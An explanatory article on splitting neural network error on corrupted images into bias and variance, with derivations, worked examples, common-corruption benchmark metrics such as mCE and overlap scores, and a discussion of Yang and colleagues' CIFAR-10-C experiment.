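# Bias and variance in neural network error on corrupted images

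## Bias, variance and the extra error on corrupted images

Neural networks that classify images make more mistakes when noise, blur, bad weather or heavy compression degrades the pictures. Statisticians split a trained predictor's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the outputs of many networks, each trained on its own sample of data, and variance is the scatter of the individual networks around that average. The extra error on corrupted images could come from mistakes the networks share, which is bias, or from mistakes that differ between networks, which is variance. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured both on CIFAR-10-C, a public collection of corrupted versions of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set, and attributed most of the extra error to bias. Two rival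 explanations in the literature are that unfamiliar inputs mainly raise variance and that bias and variance rise together.

Bias in this sense is a property of an average of networks. It is not directly related to prejudice about social groups, or to the dataset bias that the method in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) is meant to remove. In that kind of dataset bias, each class of training image tends to come with its own corruption, and a network can learn the corruption instead of the object.

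A network's size does not determine whether its extra error on corrupted images comes mostly from bias or from variance, so both have to be measured. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, attributed high variance to the large number of parameters that a flexible model has to estimate. On that view, a very large modern network's error should come mostly from variance, including its extra error on corrupted images. But Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, found that both bias and variance can shrink as a network gets wider, and Yang and colleagues found that variance first rises with width and then falls.

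### The decomposition for squared loss

Take one test image $x$ and write its label as a one-hot vector $y$, with a 1 in the place of the right class and a 0 everywhere else. A trained network returns a vector of probabilities $f(x,T)$, one for each class. Here $T$ stands for the training randomness, meaning whatever differs between one training run and the next: the sample of training images, the initial weights, the order in which the data arrive. Textbooks often let only the training sample vary, though any random quantity in the training will do, as Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. The averaged predictor is the mean output of all the networks that the training procedure could produce:

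$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_T\, f(x,T).$$

Nobody ever has this object in hand. It is an idealisation, and experimenters estimate its properties from a few networks.

The risk on the image is the expected squared distance between a network's output and the label, $\mathbb{E}_T \|y - f(x,T)\|^2$. It is 0 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives a wrong class a probability of 1. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a risk of 0.90.

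To split the risk, put the averaged predictor between the label and the output:

$$y - f = (y - \bar f) + (\bar f - f).$$

Taking the squared length of both sides gives

$$\|y - f\|^2 = \|y - \bar f\|^2 + \|\bar f - f\|^2 + 2\,(y - \bar f)\cdot(\bar f - f).$$

Now average over the training randomness. In the last term, the factor $y - \bar f$ is a constant, because neither the label nor the averaged predictor depends on which network happened to come out of training. The factor $\bar f - f$ averages to zero, because $\bar f$ is by definition the mean of $f$. The cross term therefore vanishes, which leaves

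$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T\|y - f\|^2}_{\text{risk}} = \underbrace{\|y - \bar f\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T\|f - \bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Squared bias is the risk of the averaged predictor, and variance is the expected squared distance between one network's output and the averaged predictor's output.

Many treatments include a third term, noise, for the error that even the best possible predictor would make because some images are ambiguous. Yang and colleagues compare the averaged predictor directly with the label in the dataset, so their squared bias includes any such error. Neal and colleagues do the same in their experiments and note that this assumes noiseless labels. The convention matters for corrupted images because an error counts as bias even if fog hides the object so thoroughly that no network could have identified it.

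The derivation makes no assumption about where the test image came from. It holds for each image separately, and hence for the average over any set of images, including images that the training distribution would never produce. (The test labels must not influence the training, but that is true of any honest test.) One can therefore write it down once for the clean test images and once for the corrupted ones, and subtract. With $B$ for squared bias and $V$ for variance,

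$$R_{\text{corrupted}} - R_{\text{clean}} = (B_{\text{corrupted}} - B_{\text{clean}}) + (V_{\text{corrupted}} - V_{\text{clean}}).$$

The left-hand side is the corruption gap. Yang and colleagues call it a "generalization gap", in quotation marks, but in learning theory that phrase usually means a largely unrelated quantity, the difference between a predictor's risk on new data and its error on its own training data. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) defines it this way.

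Either bracket on the right can be negative. A severe corruption that makes every network predict the same wrong class may well lower the variance, in which case the increase in bias is larger than the whole gap.

### The size of a term and its growth

Bias can be the larger part of the risk on corrupted images without being the larger part of the increase in risk from clean images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of networks has squared bias 0.30 and variance 0.05 on clean images, and squared bias 0.35 and variance 0.15 on corrupted ones. The risk rises from 0.35 to 0.50. Bias makes up 70 percent of the risk on corrupted images, but variance accounts for 0.10 of the 0.15 increase, or two thirds. The reverse can also happen. If squared bias rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and variance rises from 0.25 to 0.30, variance makes up most of the risk on corrupted images, but bias accounts for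 three quarters of the increase.

Yang and colleagues make both claims about CIFAR-10-C. It is not very surprising that bias dominates the risk on corrupted images, since it already dominated the risk on clean images in the same experiment and would probably still do so under a mild corruption, whatever the corruption's effect. Only the claim about the increase in risk bears on why networks are fragile. A plot showing that bias far exceeds variance on CIFAR-10-C does not test that claim, because the test requires comparing both terms with their values on clean images.

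Someone who only wants to lower the risk on corrupted images, not explain why it is higher there, can reasonably look at the levels of bias and variance on those images. Large variance on corrupted images is worth removing even if it was just as large on clean ones.

### Estimating both terms from two networks

The averaged predictor is out of reach, but two networks are enough for an estimate. Train them independently, and call their outputs on an image $f_1$ and $f_2$. Each scatters around $\bar f$ with variance $V$, and because the two are independent, the squared distance between them is $2V$ on average. Half the squared distance is therefore an unbiased estimate of the variance (unbiased meaning, here, correct on average over repetitions of the experiment). The mean of the two networks' squared errors estimates the risk, and subtraction gives the squared bias:

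$$\hat V = \tfrac12\|f_1 - f_2\|^2, \qquad \hat B = \tfrac12\left(\|y - f_1\|^2 + \|y - f_2\|^2\right) - \hat V.$$

The second formula simplifies to $\hat B = (y - f_1)\cdot(y - f_2)$, the inner product of the two networks' errors. Squared bias is therefore large when two independently trained networks make large errors in the same direction.

Yang and colleagues used this estimate in their main experiment. They randomly split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two halves and trained a network on each. They did this three times with a new split each time, training six networks in all. The two networks in a pair share no training images, but the results describe networks trained on only 25,000 images. To check how noisy the method was, they ran it on two separate portions of the data, and the results differed by about 0.6 percent for bias and 3 percent for variance.

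An example with one image and two possible classes illustrates the arithmetic. The correct class is class 1, so the label is (1, 0). The table gives the outputs of two networks on the clean image and under two imaginary corruptions.

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Risk | Variance | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Corruption that misleads both networks | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.30 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
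| Corruption that splits the networks | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

On the clean image the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32, with mean 0.20. The squared distance between the outputs is 0.08, so the variance is half that, 0.04, and the squared bias is the remaining 0.16. When the corruption misleads both networks, they both favour the wrong class, but their outputs are as far apart as before, so the 1.10 rise in risk is all squared bias. When the corruption splits them, one network becomes more confident in the right answer and the other becomes confident in the wrong one. The risk rises by 0.62, of which 0.60 is variance and 0.02 is squared bias.

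An estimate from one image and two networks is very rough, and an experiment averages it over a whole test set. The example also has only two classes, which makes squared bias and variance look more independent than they are. Because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, the two terms become linked once the networks' predictions are unreliable enough. Suppose there are ten classes, and each network picks one at random and puts all its confidence in it. The networks have no tendency in common, but their averaged predictor still gives every class a probability of 0.1, which is a poor prediction. The risk is 1.80, made up of 0.90 squared bias and 0.90 variance. A rise in squared bias may therefore mean only that the networks no longer favor the right class, even if they don't agree on a particular wrong one.

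### Averaging several networks

The reason to care about the split is practical. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose outputs one averages, and averaging acts on only one of the two terms. Take $M$ networks with independent training randomness and let $g = \frac1M\sum_i f_i$ be their mean output. The expected value of $g$ is still $\bar f$, so the squared bias does not move. The deviation of $g$ from $\bar f$ is the mean of $M$ independent deviations. When one squares it and takes the expectation, the products of different networks' deviations drop out, and what remains is $M$ terms of size $V$ divided by $M^2$. Hence

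$$\text{risk of the ensemble} = B + \frac{V}{M}.$$

With squared loss, averaging five networks removes 80 percent of the variance and averaging ten removes 90 percent, but averaging any number of them leaves the bias unchanged. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) stress in *Ensembling over Classifiers* that with cross-entropy loss, which most practitioners train on, averaging the probabilities can also change the bias.

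If the values in the table are exact, an ensemble of five networks lowers the risk on the clean image from 0.20 to 0.168. Where the corruption misled both networks, the risk falls only from 1.30 to 1.268, and the corruption gap stays at 1.10. Where the corruption made the networks disagree, the risk falls from 0.82 to about 0.31, and the gap shrinks from 0.62 to 0.14. For the first kind of corruption, the ensemble therefore uses five times the computation for almost no improvement. Doing better would require changing what the networks learn on average, for instance by using different training images or a different architecture.

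The risk of the average of the previous section's two networks would overestimate the squared bias, because averaging two networks only halves the variance. The formula avoids this error. For the image on which the networks disagree, the mean output is (0.5, 0.5), which has a risk of 0.50, whereas the squared bias is 0.18. Using 0.50 as the squared bias would attribute more than half of the increase in risk to bias, when nearly all of it is variance.

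Independence does a lot of work in all this. When the networks in an ensemble deviate from $\bar f$ in related ways, the products of their deviations no longer drop out. *DICE* (2021), a paper on making the members of an ensemble more diverse, quotes the general formula from earlier work by Ueda and Nakano. For networks that all come from the same training procedure it reads

$$\text{risk of the ensemble} = B + \frac{V}{M} + \left(1 - \frac1M\right) C,$$

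where $C$ is the average covariance between two members. With more and more networks the risk now approaches $B + C$ instead of $B$.

The networks in a typical ensemble are trained on the same images from different initial weights, so they share any peculiarities of that training sample. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) splits variance by source and shows that averaging over initial weights reduces the parts of the variance that involve those weights, but does not reduce the part that comes from the training data alone. If such an ensemble fails to close the corruption gap, this is therefore weaker evidence for bias than it seems, because some of the remaining gap may be variance between training samples, which would show up only if the networks were trained on different data.

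## What the common-corruption benchmarks measure

Yang and colleagues made their measurements on CIFAR-10-C, the smaller companion of a test set called ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced both in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built ImageNet-C by applying each of 15 computer-generated corruptions to every validation image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

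Common corruptions are kinds of damage that often occur in ordinary photographs and are not tailored to a particular network. They differ from adversarial examples, which an attacker makes by searching for a small change that causes a particular network to fail. A score on ImageNet-C is an average over many kinds of damage, and a network with a good score may still fail badly against an attacker.

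| Group | Corruptions in the test | Extra corruption for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. The damage can be negligible at severity 1 but often hides the object at severity 5, so *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering image representations, omits severity 5. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption from image to image, for example by giving each photograph a different fog cloud. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG compression.

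CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) uses it mainly because small images allow quick experiments. Speed matters even more when estimating variance, which requires training several networks. But in an earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of those in CIFAR-10, do not predict corruption robustness on larger images. The 2019 paper that replaced this version still supplies CIFAR-10-C, but the warning is a reason not to assume that a split between bias and variance on CIFAR-10-C carries over to ImageNet-C.

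The 2018 version also strictly prohibited training a network on any of the 75 test corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages it, because a network fitted to the test corruptions would look more robust than it is, and asks researchers to state whether they did it. Researchers can use the four extra corruptions for tuning, and they may train with other distortions, such as uniform noise. The boundary between permitted and discouraged distortions is unclear, since uniform noise looks a lot like Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists one network trained with Gaussian noise in half of every batch, with a note that CIFAR-10-C contains Gaussian noise.

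### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of network $f$ on images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error sums this over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 percent by construction, and a lower mCE is better.

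The benchmark divides a network's error by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5 percent of images under brightness changes and 92.3 percent under impulse noise, averaged over the severities. The division also gives more weight to improvements on easy corruptions. If a network's average error falls by one percentage point, its corruption error falls by about 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise.

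Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline could replace AlexNet. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, uses Gemma-3-12B as the reference for one set of questions and Molmo2-8B for another. mCE scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same reference model and the same corruptions.

The relative corruption error subtracts each network's error on clean images first:

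$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

The relative mCE is the ratio of the network's corruption gap to AlexNet's, both measured in error rates, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

The following error rates, in percent, are invented. They compare a new network with a reference network on one corruption.

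| Network | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| New | 20 | 30 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 |

The new network's errors on corrupted images sum to 270 and the reference's to 350, so the corruption error is 270/350, or 77 percent. The relative score uses the increase over clean error at each severity. These increases sum to 170 for the new network and 150 for the reference, which gives 113 percent. The new network makes fewer mistakes at every severity, but corruption raises its error by more. If its corruption error on a second corruption were 63 percent, its mCE over the two would be 70 percent.

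### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in real networks. The table gives their figures, in percent, for networks trained only on clean ImageNet images.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
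| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE falls by almost a quarter, while the relative mCE rises slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy on clean images explains most of the progress on corrupted ones, and that robustness itself had barely changed. Their published figures imply that ResNet-50 gets about 61 percent of the corrupted images wrong and AlexNet about 79 percent. Their corruption gaps, the increases in error from clean to corrupted images, are therefore about 37 and 35 points.

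The average hides large changes in both directions. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 62 percent for brightness and 79 percent for fog, but 132 percent for JPEG compression and 146 percent for elastic transformations. Relative mCE did fall with architectures after ResNet. In the same paper, ResNeXt-50 has a relative mCE of 88.6 percent, although its clean error is only one point lower than ResNet-50's, and the larger ResNeXt-101 reaches 80.1 percent.

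The apparent standstill depends on whether robustness is measured as a difference between clean and corrupted error or as a ratio of accuracies. AlexNet is right on only 56.5 percent of clean images, so it has fewer correct answers to lose, and under impulse noise it loses most of them. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measures robustness as accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The average error rates above give a ratio of about 0.37 for AlexNet and 0.51 for ResNet-50, a clear improvement. The difference is the natural choice for splitting the extra error into bias and variance, because the two terms add up to the risk. But it is risky to compare differences between networks with very different clean errors, because a larger difference may just mean that a network had more correct answers to lose.

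### What one network's error rate leaves out

All of these scores are calculated from the error rate of one trained network, so they cannot separate bias from variance. Suppose that every network from some training procedure gets 40 percent of a corrupted test set wrong. The networks might all fail on the same images, or a different random 40 percent of them might fail on each image. The corruption error is the same in both cases.

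Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged a ResNet-50's predictions over ten crops of each image, including mirror images. Accuracy improved, but the mCE improved no more than expected from the gain in accuracy. This procedure uses a single network and varies only the view of the image, so the result is not evidence about variance between training runs.

Their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, is easy to mistake for a measure of variance. It consists of short sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes very slightly from one frame to the next, for example by sliding one pixel to the side. There are ten kinds of change. Write $k_{i,t}$ for the class that the network predicts on frame $t$ of sequence $i$. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the predicted class differs:

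$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,t) \text{ with } t < n \text{ and } k_{i,t+1} \neq k_{i,t}}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

Frames in a noise sequence do not build on one another, so each noisy frame is compared with the clean first frame. A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's. When the image slowly changed in scale, ResNet-18's prediction changed between 15.6 percent of neighbouring frame pairs, which is a lot for such small changes. ResNet-50's mean flip rate is 58.0 percent of AlexNet's, so stability improved a good deal while relative mCE did not improve.

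A flip is a difference between $f(x,T)$ and $f(x',T)$, the predictions of one network on two images. Variance comes from differences between $f(x,T)$ and $f(x,T')$, the predictions of two networks on the same image. Either can occur without the other. If every network switches from "dog" to "cat" at the twelfth frame of a sequence, they all flip, but the variance is zero at every frame. If half the networks predict "dog" throughout and the other half predict "cat", the variance is large even though no network flips.

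### Overlapping corruptions

An average over 15 corruptions is only as informative as the corruptions are different. Laugros and colleagues developed a score for the overlap between two of them, $c_1$ and $c_2$. They train three copies of a network: a standard one on clean images, $m_1$ with $c_1$ applied to half of each training batch, and $m_2$ with $c_2$ applied in the same way. Writing $R_c^m$ for the ratio of network $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ to its clean accuracy, the overlap is

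$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

The first fraction compares how much training with $c_1$ helps on $c_2$ to how much training with $c_2$ itself helps, and the second swaps the two corruptions. A score of 0.5 means that training with one corruption and testing on the other brings, on average, half the benefit of training with the tested corruption. A corruption has an overlap of 1 with itself.

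Laugros and colleagues computed the overlap score for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, and two different architectures gave very similar results. The corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap with one another, and the three kinds of noise overlap heavily. Noise, blur and pixelation contribute the most overlap and make up eight of the 15 corruptions, so the benchmark counts an improvement on texture damage several times.

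To test this, they compared a standard ResNet-50 with four networks whose training methods improve ImageNet-C scores. They also found two corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints over the edge of the image, and "obstruction" covers a random square. The figures are average corruption errors in percent.

| Training | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
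|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized images added | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods help more on the overlapping group. That group starts with a higher error, so it has more room to improve, but its gains are also proportionally larger. On border and obstruction, three of the four networks do worse than the standard network. A network can therefore have a better mCE than the standard one and still do worse on ordinary damage.

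The same imbalance affects any bias-variance split that averages over the 15 corruptions. If noise led all networks to the same wrong answers while fog made them disagree, the average would mostly reflect the noise. Reporting the split for each corruption would be more informative.

The amount of overlap probably depends on the network. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a large pretrained transformer on blurred or noisy images improved its accuracy on that family of corruptions but neither helped nor harmed it on other families. Laugros and colleagues, who used convolutional networks, found that noise and blur overlap. The evidence on transfer between types of blur is also mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite 2016 experiments by Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich as evidence that training on one type of blur is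 not enough to cope with others, while Laugros and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that training on camera shake helps with defocus. Partial transfer would be consistent with both descriptions.

Researchers do not agree on how many corruptions to average. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) averages CIFAR-10-C accuracy by severity over 19 types, including the four meant for validation. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports the average over the original 15 separately from the average over all of them, and adds a collection of less similar corruptions that Mintun, Kirillov and Xie published in 2021.

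### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

ImageNet-C is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. It is convenient because each corrupted image has a clean version, so the difference in error between them can only come from the corruption. But the benchmark is artificial. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often corruptions occur in the world, whereas ImageNet-C weights them equally, so frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression even though it affects far fewer photographs. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added 3D Common Corruptions to *RobustBench*, which they run, in May 2022, partly because the new set includes more realistic corruptions.

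Good results on synthetic corruptions do not guarantee good results on natural shifts. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large vision model trained on images without labels. With a linear classifier added, the model is the most robust on ImageNet-C of those compared in the paper. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contain deliberately difficult but uncorrupted photographs, it scores slightly below another model, Perception Encoder. The two abilities are evidently related, since DINOv3 does well on both, but a measurement of bias and variance under synthetic noise may not hold for unusual objects or viewpoints.

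### Current scores

According to RobustBench, a standard WideResNet has an accuracy of 94.8 percent on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.5 percent on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, a gap of about 21 points. As of August 2025, the best accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C leaderboard was 92.8 percent, shared by two entries. Their clean accuracy is between 96 and 97 percent, so their gap is only about 4 points. One of the two is an ensemble, so its score already includes any gain from averaging. The newest entries date from 2022, so the leaderboard is not a good guide to more recent models.

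Recent work tends to start from large pretrained models. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of several such models. With a DINOv3 model of 307 million parameters, accuracy was 98.8 percent on clean CIFAR-10, 95.6 percent under contrast changes, 88.4 percent under speckle noise and 87.5 percent under motion blur. These results cover only three corruptions, one of them from the validation set, so they cannot be compared with the leaderboard's average over 15, but blur and noise clearly still reduce accuracy after pretraining on this scale. Odonnat and colleagues also trained classifiers on clean features and tested them on corrupted images. As the severity rose, the most useful features were found in earlier layers. Some of the error on corrupted images may therefore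 come from using the final layer when an earlier one still has the information.

OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet c* lists published results for ImageNet-C. As of November 2025, the lowest mCE in the list was 28.2 percent, for the largest version of DINOv2. A standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 percent, and one trained with AugMix has 65.3 percent. DINOv2's mCE falls sharply with model size. Its four versions, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, have mCEs of 54.4, 42.7, 31.5 and 28.2 percent. Its successor, DINOv3, is not in the list but appears to have improved on this, since it was the most robust model in its own paper's comparison.

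### Corruptions in web-scale training data

These large models learned from huge collections of images, many of them from the web, so blur and compression may not be new to them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most of ImageNet-C is now familiar to models trained on such data. If so, a good score may show only that a model has already seen the test corruptions.

They offer three pieces of evidence. First, they searched for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a very large public collection of web images, and easily found pictures with similar damage. Second, they made a new benchmark, LAION-C, with six highly artificial distortions. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it as short, bent vertical lines. Their models' performance had levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 broad classes, but still varied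 widely on LAION-C. Third, they measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares collections of images in the feature space of a pretrained network. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

The search shows that such images exist in LAION, but not how common they are. The difficulty of LAION-C is ambiguous evidence, as Li and colleagues partly acknowledge, because a model could also score highly on ImageNet-C by generalising well. LAION-C may also be harder because it removes more of the picture. Its "stickers" distortion covers about two thirds of the object at the lowest intensity. But a good deal of usable information remains, since fine-tuning one model on the distortions raised its accuracy from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on stickers and from 51.2 to 93.6 percent on vertical lines. Clean ImageNet photographs would also lie at some distance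 from LAION, so corruption does not account for all of the distance of 40. The evidence makes it plausible that ImageNet-C is less new to these models than LAION-C is, but it does not show that they have seen enough noisy or blurred images to have learned to handle them.

The best models also do fairly well on distortions that were probably not in their training data. On LAION-C, the top model, a version of EVA, reached 67.5 percent accuracy, compared with 55.2 percent for the best human observer and 19.9 percent for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Familiarity with the test corruptions therefore probably doesn't explain all of the progress on ImageNet-C.

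Other results suggest that training on such images from the web is not sufficient either. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, classifies only 25.7 percent of ImageNet-C correctly without further training. Its accuracy is 55.0 percent under brightness changes and 13.0 percent under Gaussian noise. In *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP starts from about 61 percent on CIFAR-10-C and 25 percent on ImageNet-C, and a method that adapts it during testing raises these to 77.9 and 36.1 percent. Studies of adaptation often test only at severity 5, which would help explain the low figures, so they may not be comparable with averages over all severities. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common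 Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday change, such as JPEG compression and brightness adjustments. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the changes also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the models.

When a model trained on web images makes an error on a noisy photograph, such noise may have been rare in its training data rather than absent. Yang and colleagues trained their networks only on CIFAR-10, so their training data contained none of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, apart from any blur and poor light in the original photographs. Theorists call this support mismatch, meaning that the test contains kinds of input that have zero probability under the training distribution. A split between bias and variance measured on these networks may not hold for a model whose training data included some of the corruptions.

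## The view that the extra error is mostly bias

Networks trained only on clean photographs learn very little about noise or fog, whichever clean photographs they are trained on. They may well make the same mistakes on corrupted images as a result, which is the basic reason to expect bias. The argument isn't conclusive, because the networks could also make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured which of the two happens, and their experiment on CIFAR-10-C is the main evidence for this view.

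### How the experiment worked

The networks were versions of ResNet34, a 34-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that skip some layers. Each layer applies filters, which are small pattern detectors slid across its input. The first group of layers has $w$ filters per layer, and the next three groups have $2w$, $4w$ and $8w$. Yang and colleagues varied the width $w$ from 2 to 64, and they give 16 as the regular width for CIFAR-10. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the widest network has about a thousand times as many weights as the narrowest.

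For each width, they trained six networks, one on each half of three random splits, with 25,000 images per half. The loss was the squared distance between the one-hot label and the softmax output, the probabilities the network computes from its raw class scores. They used the three pairs of networks to estimate variance and squared bias on the clean test images, and then on CIFAR-10-C without further training.

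The two networks in a pair differ in their training images, initial weights and data order, so the variance estimate reflects all three sources. Because the same networks classify both the clean and the corrupted test images, any difference between the two results must come from the images. One weakness of the design is that all three splits reuse the same 50,000 images. The pairs are not independent of one another, so averaging over them removes less noise than averaging over three fresh datasets would.

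### Both terms rise, and bias rises more

On clean images, squared bias falls steadily as the networks get wider, while variance first rises and then falls. Variance is small compared with bias at every width, so the risk also falls as the networks get wider. On the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, both terms are higher, and bias again makes up most of the risk. Yang and colleagues conclude that the extra risk on corrupted images comes mainly from increased bias, with a smaller contribution from variance.

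Plotting the results over a range of widths helps because an experiment at a single width could fall where variance peaks, which would make variance look more important than it is for most networks. Showing the curves for clean and corrupted images side by side also helps, because readers can see how much each term grows.

The exact contributions of bias and variance are unknown. Yang and colleagues published the corruption results only as curves, with no table of values in the paper or its appendix. The instructions for their code, *Rethink BiasVariance Tradeoff*, explain how to run the evaluation on CIFAR-10-C but don't give its results.

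The axis labels give a rough idea of the scale. In the plots comparing ResNets of three depths, the labels for squared bias run from 0.10 to 0.35 on clean images and from 0.35 to 0.55 on corrupted ones. The labels for variance run from 0.03 to 0.09 on clean images and from 0.08 to 0.18 on corrupted ones. If the widest networks lie near the bottom of both bias ranges, their squared bias rose by about 0.25. The rise in variance was unlikely to be much more than 0.15, the distance from the bottom of the clean range to the top of the corrupted one, and it was probably smaller at any given width.

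These are limits read from the edges of a plot, not measurements, but they fit the claim that most of the increase is bias, at least for wide networks. They also suggest that variance roughly doubled, which would mean the networks agreed with one another less on corrupted images than on clean ones. The abstract describes the growth in variance as relatively small, which must mean small compared with the growth in bias.

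The published curves also do not show whether the networks gave the same wrong answers or merely stopped favouring the right one. Either would raise squared bias, but each would need a different explanation.

### Deeper networks

Yang and colleagues also compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, all trained on the same schedule. They replaced the standard ResNet50's blocks with the simpler kind used in the two shallower networks, so that only the depth changed.

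On clean images, deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance. Variance differed by only around 0.01, much less than bias did, so the risk usually fell with depth. The exception was ResNet50, which at large widths had slightly higher bias than the shallower networks. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training such a deep network with the simpler block. With the standard block, bias fell and variance rose with depth across networks of 26, 38 and 50 layers. The same happened across three depths of VGG, an older design without shortcuts.

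Among ResNet18, 34 and 50, the deeper networks again had lower bias, higher variance and a lower error rate on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. Yang and colleagues infer that making networks deeper may reduce the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar images, because depth reduces bias, which they hold mainly responsible for the drop. They expect a limit, because variance keeps growing with depth and could eventually outweigh the reduction in bias.

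The inference is sound for the error rate on corrupted images but weaker for the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images. Depth also lowers bias on clean images. If it lowers bias by the same amount on both test sets, a deeper network makes fewer mistakes on both, but the drop stays the same. Yang and colleagues do not report whether the gap between the clean and corrupted bias curves shrinks with depth.

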